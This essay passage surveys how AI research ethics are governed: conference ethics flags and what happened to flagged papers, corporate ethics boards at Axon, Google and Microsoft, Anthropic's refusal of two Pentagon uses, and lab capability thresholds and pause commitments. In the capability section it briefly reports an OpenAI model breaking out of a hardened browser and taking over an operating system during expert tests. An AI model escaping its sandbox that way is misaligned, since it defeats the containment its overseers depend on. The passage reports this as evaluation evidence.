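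About 22% of the reviews raised questions of policy, such as whether an institutional review board had approved a study. About 70% raised questions that needed more judgement. One reviewer worried that white supremacists could use voice-conversion software to harass people.

The ethics reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in two thirds of their reviews and removing something in only 6%. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce it, which could also mean further discussion.

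A few requests went further. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. Another objected to a paper's use of 80 Million Tiny Images, one of the withdrawn datasets. The researchers agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier published paper had. This would be a real change in method, and a fairly easy one because other image datasets were available.

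Some ethics reviewers thought it unfair to hold one team responsible for a whole field's habits. One reviewed a paper that used two large, ethically questionable image datasets, and argued that because the datasets were well established, using them shouldn't count against this team alone. That is fair to the team, but if every reviewer reasons this way, the field can keep using a questionable dataset indefinitely.

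Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. This probably overstates how willing authors are in general, because most of the sampled papers had been accepted. Authors replied to only 31% of all ethics reviews that year, including the private ones.

Liu and colleagues studied what authors said they would do but didn't check the final papers. The conference verified changes only when it had accepted a paper conditionally, so other authors could promise a change, get their paper accepted and leave the change out.

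### What happened after rejection

Rejected authors have even less reason to keep a promise, because they can submit the paper elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed flagged papers after they left ICLR. The study used ICLR because it publishes submissions and reviews even for rejected papers, whereas NeurIPS and ICML do so only if the authors agree.

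The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The 2021 data contained no public flags, so the count starts in 2022. It rose from 107 that year to 1,100 in 2026.

The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. To find later versions of these, the researchers searched a database of scholarly works using titles, authors' names and important terms from the abstracts. This produced 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 likely matches. They then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 pairs that were clearly from the same project.

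For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. For a privacy concern, for example, they would look for changes to identifiers or data access. They counted consent, release, access and oversight as procedures, and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods.

| Change between versions | Papers | Share of 446 |
|---|---|---|
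| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers (17%), the changes went beyond wording. Some authors removed identifying details or obtained approval from a review board. Others added safety evaluations or changed how they released their data.

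Nishi and colleagues call this low rate concerning for a process meant to make research safer. But many of the flags may have been mistaken. Both ethics reviewers found no real ethical issue in 35% of the NeurIPS papers. If the same share applied to the 446 papers, about 290 had something to fix, and the 76 changes would be 26% of those, assuming none came from mistaken flags. Some changes counted as "mainly wording" may also have been all that the reviewer asked for.

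Many of these authors may never have heard from an ethics specialist. In 2023 ICLR's organisers sent at least 20 of the 190 flagged papers for detailed ethics review, giving priority to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 10. A rejected paper may well have received only a ticked box and a technical reviewer's comment. The study is therefore better evidence about flags than about full ethics reviews.

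### What authors said in public and in private

To understand why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. In 11, the research seemed to have changed; in six, the authors already followed the practice in question; and in eight, nothing seemed to have changed.

Authors often replied to the ethics criticism at length and partly conceded it, but some of these concessions were missing from the next version. This makes sense because reviewers can raise a score after reading a reply but have no influence over the paper once ICLR rejects it. Some authors also argued that the criticism reflected another field's conventions and wasn't a good reason to change their research. The paper doesn't report how many of the 25 dropped a concession.

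Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, and those who hadn't flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who wanted a better score therefore had more to gain by answering the technical criticism.

The researchers also invited the 25 papers' authors to interviews, and three agreed. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and thought peer review existed "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

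The remaining author accepted several criticisms but saw the main one as a matter of presentation. The team cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to label data again. The author described peer review as an "editorial process", although the new labelling took a lot of work. Authors may change their research more than they admit, or for reasons they don't connect with the reviewers. Three interviews are too few to show which is more common.

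### What the missing papers could hide

Nishi and colleagues could not trace 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, and the overall result depends heavily on what happened to those papers. They acknowledge that some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have.

| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced papers | Total changed or dropped | Share of 1,857 |
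|---|---|---|
| The authors changed and dropped none | 76 | 4% |
| They changed 17%, as in the traced papers | 316 | 17% |
| They dropped half and left the rest unchanged | 782 | 42% |
| They changed or dropped all of them | 1,487 | 80% |

Both extremes are unlikely. Many of the flags date from 2026, so some authors had less than a year to publish a new version. The search also worked best for papers that kept a similar title, abstract and author list, so projects redesigned because of the flag were harder to find, which could make the 17% too low.

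But authors abandon papers for many reasons, and all of these had already failed to get into one conference. Somebody could test whether the flags made a difference by running the same search on rejected papers without flags. If about 76% of those were also untraceable, the missing papers would not be evidence that flags stop research. Nishi and colleagues have published their code for collecting and matching papers, so the test would be fairly easy.

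Under ACL's system, authors see a paper's reviews before deciding whether to submit it to the conference. They submitted 19 of 24 papers with minor ethical issues, but only 7 of 26 with serious ones. The serious findings may have discouraged them, but those papers may also have had worse technical reviews. The figures don't show whether authors gave up the work or took it elsewhere, which would be displacement.

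The analysis also omits the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. These include the papers ICLR accepted conditionally, where reviewers had the most power to insist on changes.

### Did the flag cause the changes?

Ethics flags may not have caused even the 76 observed changes. Authors usually also get several technical reviews, and they often have months to improve a paper before resubmitting it. They might add a check for leaked data because it makes their results more convincing, or seek a review board's approval because a journal requires it.

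The study has no comparison group of similar papers without a flag, so nobody knows how many of the 76 would have changed anyway. The review histories help a little because they show whether a reviewer asked for the change, but an author may already have planned to make it.

The inconsistency of flagging could help researchers study its effects. If luck partly determines whether a paper on face recognition gets a flag, they could compare flagged and unflagged papers on that subject with similar scores. The comparison would be imperfect, since reviewers probably flag the more worrying papers more often, but it would be better than none.

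The study also can't detect a delayed effect. An author may leave a flagged paper as it is but collect data more carefully for the next one. NAACL's ethics chairs reviewed every flagged paper with a written justification, even when it had no chance of acceptance, partly because they hoped for this kind of learning.

### Making flags follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell each new conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags. The authors would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the new version. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs wouldn't see the old review, its scores or the name of the earlier conference.

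The case for disclosing earlier flags is strong if flagging is still as inconsistent as it was in 2021. If the second conference resembled NeurIPS that year, authors who ignored a concern would have roughly an 87% chance of avoiding another flag. Disclosure would give them a reason to address the concern before resubmitting.

But the same inconsistency makes the proposal risky for innocent authors. One reviewer who misunderstood a paper, or just disliked it, could create extra work for its authors at every later conference. It would be fairer to carry forward only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. It would also help to require a written reason for every flag, as ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* already do.

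Authors could also hide a flag. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers and, if a paper is accepted, lets its authors decide whether to publish their ethics reviews (NeurIPS, 2025). Another conference would therefore need confidential records to catch a false answer.

More reviewing would also need more people. If NeurIPS had given each of the 958 flagged papers in 2024 two ethics reviews, its 377 ethics reviewers would have had to write about five each, the most its call for volunteers asked of them (NeurIPS (2024)). Better matching would help, since reviewers' expertise hasn't always fitted the problems. In 2021 NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and fairness for 34 papers flagged for those issues, but only 13 with legal expertise for 28 papers flagged for legal issues.

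### Reviewing before the experiments

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences should require an early ethics submission, while authors can still change their data and experiments. NAACL's ethics chairs make the best argument for this, which is that if researchers violated people's privacy when collecting data, nothing they write in the paper can fix it.

Reviewing every project early would take a lot of work. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and had 641 ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). If each project needed one early review, every ethics reviewer would have about 34 plans to read. The real number would be higher, because many plans never become papers. By comparison, Stanford's panel handled just over 160 proposals in roughly its first four years.

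Early review would also slow researchers down in a field where a rival may publish first. Authors often don't know at the start which conference they will choose, and a project can change so much that the review no longer applies. Company researchers may not want to show their plans to outsiders.

A conference could limit these drawbacks by requiring early review only for projects that collect new data about people or build systems to identify them. NeurIPS already searches for some of these subjects by keyword. Authors would still have to recognise that the rule applied to them, and the conference would have to reject good papers whose authors had skipped the early review.

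Organisers have been reluctant to use that power. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that conferences should teach researchers about possible harms rather than "impose penalties". The Computational Complexity post accepts that a conference may reject work that violates professional ethics, but warns against rejecting papers because reviewers dislike the results or the questions. A rule about early review would partly avoid that danger, because organisers could enforce it without judging whether they liked a paper's findings.

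## Company ethics boards and lists of refused uses

A conference can reject a paper, but it can't control what a company sells. If the engineers who built the through-wall breathing sensor founded a start-up, whoever ran it could decide to offer the device to landlords without peer review.

Some technology companies have set up deliberative devices for such decisions. The table compares three common arrangements.

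| Arrangement | Who deliberates | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Outside advisers | Academics, former officials, campaigners | Advise, criticise in public, resign |
| Internal review of sensitive products | Employees, with executives deciding the hardest cases | Require changes, limit sales or refuse them |
| Published list of refused uses | Executives, who write the list in advance | Turn away customers who want a listed use |

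(Capability thresholds are a separate device, since they depend on what an AI model can do, not on who wants to use it.) A company can abolish any of the three arrangements it sets up, so the most useful evidence is how companies behaved once restraint became expensive.

### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, also sells body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board was not fully independent, because Axon picked the first members and paid each of them up to $15,000 a year plus travel, according to Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It*.

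The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) set out a four-step process for weighing a product's benefits and drawbacks, and gave the board's early conclusions on face recognition. A body camera with face matching could compare everyone an officer passes with a list of wanted people. After a year of meetings and research, the board concluded that the technology wasn't reliable enough for this, and it was particularly concerned about unequal accuracy across races and genders. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed.

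Axon gave up a product it could have sold, which is an effect at the highest level. But several American cities were banning police face recognition at the time, which made the product less attractive. Axon also continued its research, including work on reducing bias, and didn't rule out using face recognition on its cameras later. The board had objected largely because it considered the technology unreliable, so better software would weaken the objection.

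The second test came in 2022, when Axon wanted to put a Taser on a drone. The board voted eight to four against a small trial with police. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced it would develop Taser-equipped drones, place them in schools and other potential targets, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Former board members later said Axon had broken a promise to consult them on such decisions.

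Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board, a majority, resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted its Taser drone project the same day. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the drone announcement had been meant to start a conversation (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

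The board's vote didn't prevent the announcement, but resignations from the board seem to have helped stop the project within hours. Publicity was evidently the members' strongest power, but they could use it only once, and afterwards most of the people who knew Axon's plans well enough to criticise them had left the board.

Smith said the Taser drone was paused, not cancelled. Axon later formed a new advisory council and moved further into drones. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and soldiers, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which detects and stops drones.

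Axon has returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that checked faces against a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, as Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) reported. Up to 50 officers wore them that month, and no other force had tried Axon's version, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. A former chair of Axon's old ethics board raised concerns about the trial. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

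The 2019 advice therefore delayed the product by about six years, a substantial effect that may have spared some people a wrongful stop. Axon never promised a permanent ban, but the board that had found the technology too unreliable in 2019 was no longer there to assess whether it had improved enough.

### Google's council and Microsoft's reviewers

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outside advisers on the ethics of advanced technology, which was to meet four times that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

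Google announced the council's members before deciding what the council was for or how to choose them, so the argument was entirely about who belonged on it. The council's collapse shows how easily a company can end a body that has no budget, rules or allies inside the company. The council had no power over products, and its collapse shows little about whether outside advice works.

Microsoft relies mainly on its own staff. Employees must report a project for "sensitive uses" review if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. A central office examines each case with engineers, researchers and lawyers. Senior executives decide the hardest cases. A product manager would have to report the plan to sell the breathing sensor to landlords, and the reviewers might limit sales to rescue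 services.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2019 about two of the refusals below. The other decisions come from a 2022 post by Natasha Crampton, who heads the company's responsible AI office.

| Product or request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in the cars and body cameras of a Californian police force | Declined, because the software was more likely to misidentify women and minorities |
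| Face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country with few political freedoms | Declined |
| Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's voice | Limited to approved customers and uses, with checks that the speaker had taken part |
| Software that guesses a person's emotions, age or gender from their face | Withdrawn from general sale in 2022, with a year for existing customers to stop |

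The last case is the most impressive because customers were already using the software when Microsoft gave it up. Microsoft did so partly because scientists disagreed about whether emotions can be read reliably from faces. It kept some of the functions for an app that describes the world to blind people, which was a more careful decision than a simple ban.

These are still cases that Microsoft chose to publicise. Its 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions to the review since 2019 but gave no refusal rate. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the reviewers were overruled.

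The review also depends on someone recognising a sensitive use, and a review before sale can't catch a use that the customer adopts later and doesn't mention. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Cloud storage is a very ordinary computing product. Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut off some of the unit's services. Brad Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on information that Microsoft said it couldn't see because of its customers' privacy.

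### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

A company can try to decide in advance which uses to refuse by publishing a list of them. At Google, about 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later, in June 2018, it published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

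The protest came before the list, so the list didn't cause Google's departure from Maven, but it may have influenced a later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so Google's departure clearly moved the work to other companies.

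Google later returned to military work within the wording of its pledge. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The pledge on weapons covered only technologies whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, so it didn't cover cloud computing.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

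Those are serious reasons for a company to work with a democracy's army, but they don't explain why Google needed to drop its ban on surveillance that breaks international norms. The change also made Google harder to hold to account, because an outsider can check whether a company has built a weapon but not whether its due diligence was "appropriate". In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used government records to document close work with the military by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

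### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, kept refusing two uses when the same customer demanded that it allow them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

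Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a picture of anyone's life. His argument about weapons was narrower. He said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them, and Anthropic had offered to help improve its reliability. The refusal on weapons could therefore lapse as the technology improves, like the Axon board's advice on face recognition, while the refusal on surveillance rests more on principle.

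The Pentagon's main argument was about whether a contractor may limit how the military uses its product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, as Fortune (2026) reported. If so, the restrictions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with the administration, makes the practical case that a military that depends on a supplier's software needs to know the supplier won't reserve control over lawful operations.

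The court's findings weaken that worry here, though it is a reasonable one to have about any essential supplier. The military limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see directly how the department used Claude, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the government. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

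Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to prevent authorised work.

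Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to put contractors who use Claude at legal risk. According to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case was still open on 20 November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, though the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it.

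Keeping to its list put Anthropic's business at risk. The company told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The effect on what the military does is much less clear. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards that reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance and forbid directing fully autonomous weapons, according to an analysis from the University of Oxford. Because OpenAI hasn't published the contract, outsiders can't tell whether those safeguards preserve a version of Anthropic's limits or whether the refusal mainly changed the supplier.

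Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers also sent their company a letter asking for similar limits. A letter like this had helped produce Google's pledge nearly eight years earlier.

A company can also make exceptions to its public list. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from developing weapons or tracking people without their consent, but lets the company agree to different terms with a government if it judges the safeguards adequate. A ban in a policy also doesn't guarantee that the product follows it. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November 2026 test in which several companies' models, including Anthropic's, marked military targets in images. Anthropic called the result "not acceptable".

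### Why internal reviewers lose arguments

Disputes like these reach the newspapers because executives are involved. Most ethical objections inside a company come from people with much less power. Three interview studies help explain what happens to these objections.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found gaps between the companies' stated policies, everyday practice and results, and described three obstacles to this work.

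The first was the launch schedule. Product teams work towards a release date, and an ethics specialist who raises a problem looks like a cause of delay. Suppose the sensor company plans to launch in March and its ethicist discovers in February that the device works through bedroom walls. A new antenna would take until autumn and a warning in the manual would take an afternoon, so the company could choose the warning without anyone being malicious.

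Companies also reward results they can measure, such as a 4% increase in sales, and ethicists can't easily measure the harm they prevent, such as stalking. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. A specialist might spend a year persuading one product manager, then have to start again with another. These conditions left individuals to take the risk of raising problems themselves, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

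Ordinary engineers face similar limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance. Many could identify a problem but couldn't get it fixed, because they depended on the job or because the company had reasons to carry on. Ethics training therefore looks like an incomplete answer. Do and colleagues interviewed computer scientists who had lacked a process for thinking about consequences, but many of the engineers in this study had already done that thinking and lacked the authority to act on it.

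For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals about how ethics staff influence products. The interviewees rarely had authority over products, so they presented ethical problems as legal risks or quality defects. This often helped. A product manager who won't discuss justice may still fix software that fails for dark-skinned customers, because the failure is a bug and could lead to a lawsuit. But the approach leaves out harms that are legal and that customers don't mind. For example, a sensor that reliably detects a tenant's breathing for a landlord works as intended, so ethics staff can't report it as defective.

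Interviews are limited evidence. People who agree to talk may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and an ethicist who lost an argument may blame the deadline when the product manager had a better case. None of the three studies compared the products of companies with strong and weak reviews. Still, the studies reached similar findings with different groups of people.

Microsoft had a formal review for sensitive uses of AI, but in March 2023 it dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team. The team, which once had about 30 people, had helped product designers apply the company's principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The review continued because Microsoft kept its central responsible AI office, but fewer people worked alongside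 designers, where they could raise a problem while it was still easy to fix.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call much of this "ethics washing". The legal scholar Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that companies promote voluntary ethics partly to avoid binding regulation. A board or a set of principles lets a company look responsible and tell lawmakers it is handling the problem, while remaining free to do as it likes. Google's short-lived council and deleted pledge fit this description well, as does Axon's drone announcement, since the company enjoyed the credibility of an ethics board but ignored the board's vote.

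The best reply to the charge that these devices are purely cosmetic is that some companies gave up something real for them. Microsoft withdrew software that customers were using, and Anthropic risked far more money than good publicity was likely to bring in. A public commitment also gives other people grounds to criticize the company. Google's employees and journalists could point to the exact sentences it had removed, and Axon's advisers could embarrass it because it had advertised their independence. The philosopher and lawyer Elettra Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that people shouldn't give up on moral argument just because companies misuse it.

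This reply counters the claim that company ethics is always for show. It doesn't answer Wagner's worry about regulation, because a sincere company can still replace its executives, lose patience or meet a customer it feels unable to refuse. Amodei himself argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, and Anthropic's contract could restrict only what the government did with Claude. A law against such surveillance would have covered every supplier.

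## Capability thresholds at AI laboratories: how they are meant to stop development

A list of refused uses applies to customers, but an AI model can be dangerous before it has customers. For example, a model may be able to break into other people's computers while it is still being trained. Most leading AI companies have therefore also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds, describes the tests for them, and specifies what the company must do when a model crosses one.

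The engineers with the through-wall breathing sensor could similarly promise to stop work if the sensor ever detected a person through two brick walls, and to resume only when they had a way to prevent misuse. They would be deciding what was too dangerous before they knew whether they could build it.

### From a danger to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one of the most explicit rules for stopping. For cybersecurity, it works like this:

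1. **Danger.** OpenAI chooses which abilities to track. Each must offer a plausible route to "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
2. **Threshold.** Each area has two levels. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.
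3. **Test.** Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker would try to get around refusals. They can also ask outside experts to investigate.
4. **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
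5. **Response.** A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

The fourth step involves a lot of judgement because a test score alone isn't enough to decide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence on Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took over an operating system.

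Companies usually run these tests before release, after they have trained the model. OpenAI can test a partly trained model, but only if it first forecasts a severe risk during development.

OpenAI lists two signs that a model is Critical in self-improvement. The earlier sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is that AI has sped up research so much that, for several months, a generation of progress has taken a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps only four weeks. This second warning can come late, because after three months at that pace the company would already be about three generations further on.

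The halt also has a weakness in that it lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the 2025 framework left the safeguards for the Critical level to be written later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that year, criticized the company for not having worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was still promising to revise it, and two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI therefore had to decide what the highest level required when it already had a model at that level and a commercial interest in the answer.

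### Limits on training, internal use and release

A company can limit training a model, its use by the company's staff, or its release to customers. Only a limit on training directly affects what the company builds. Delaying release until safeguards are ready may protect the public well, but the model already exists, and someone could steal it.

Limits on internal use can affect what AI companies build next, because they use their models to write code and run experiments for later ones. Keeping a new model away from researchers for two months could slow work on its successor.

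OpenAI paid more attention to training during 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and release. For example, researchers are to confine models to isolated computer environments, while protections at release also cover customer misuse.

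Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have comparable policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) once included a promise to pause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, identifies conditions for halting development in eight policies, including an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework.

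| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | 3.0, February 2026; updated to 3.3 in May | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | AI Safety Levels, now discussed in an appendix | Critical levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Halt to development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Promise to pause dropped in version 3.0 | Conditions for halting in an earlier version |
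| Outside scrutiny | Independent tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Outside review of the company's risk reports | Limited |

The last entry for Google DeepMind is based on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment. It found the new version better overall, particularly because of the tracked levels and stronger security, but called the section on governance "thin". At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to use it.

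### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to do something similar. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories.

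Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework would identify the thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how the company would stay below them. If safeguards couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

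The promise covers development as well as release, so as written it is one of the strongest devices in this field. But it is voluntary, and each company writes its own thresholds, so a company that regards few risks as intolerable can keep the promise without ever stopping development.

METR's list gives a rough idea of compliance. It includes 12 companies with published policies, ten of which were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. All 12 companies explain how they can update their policies, but only eight explain when they would halt development. Six of the original 16 signatories had a policy with such conditions, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

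These figures only show what companies wrote, and some companies may have published a framework after METR made its list. Checking whether a company kept its promise not to develop a model is much harder. An outsider would need to know how risky the model looked during training, what safeguards were available and whether work continued anyway, and the company has most of that evidence.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

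Anthropic's 2023 policy divided AI models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. If the company's models improved faster than it could put those protections in place, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

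Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap for its safety work and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. Press reports said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasons were that the industry hadn't reached the consensus about risks that the company had hoped for, that there was little effective regulation, and that competition had intensified. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

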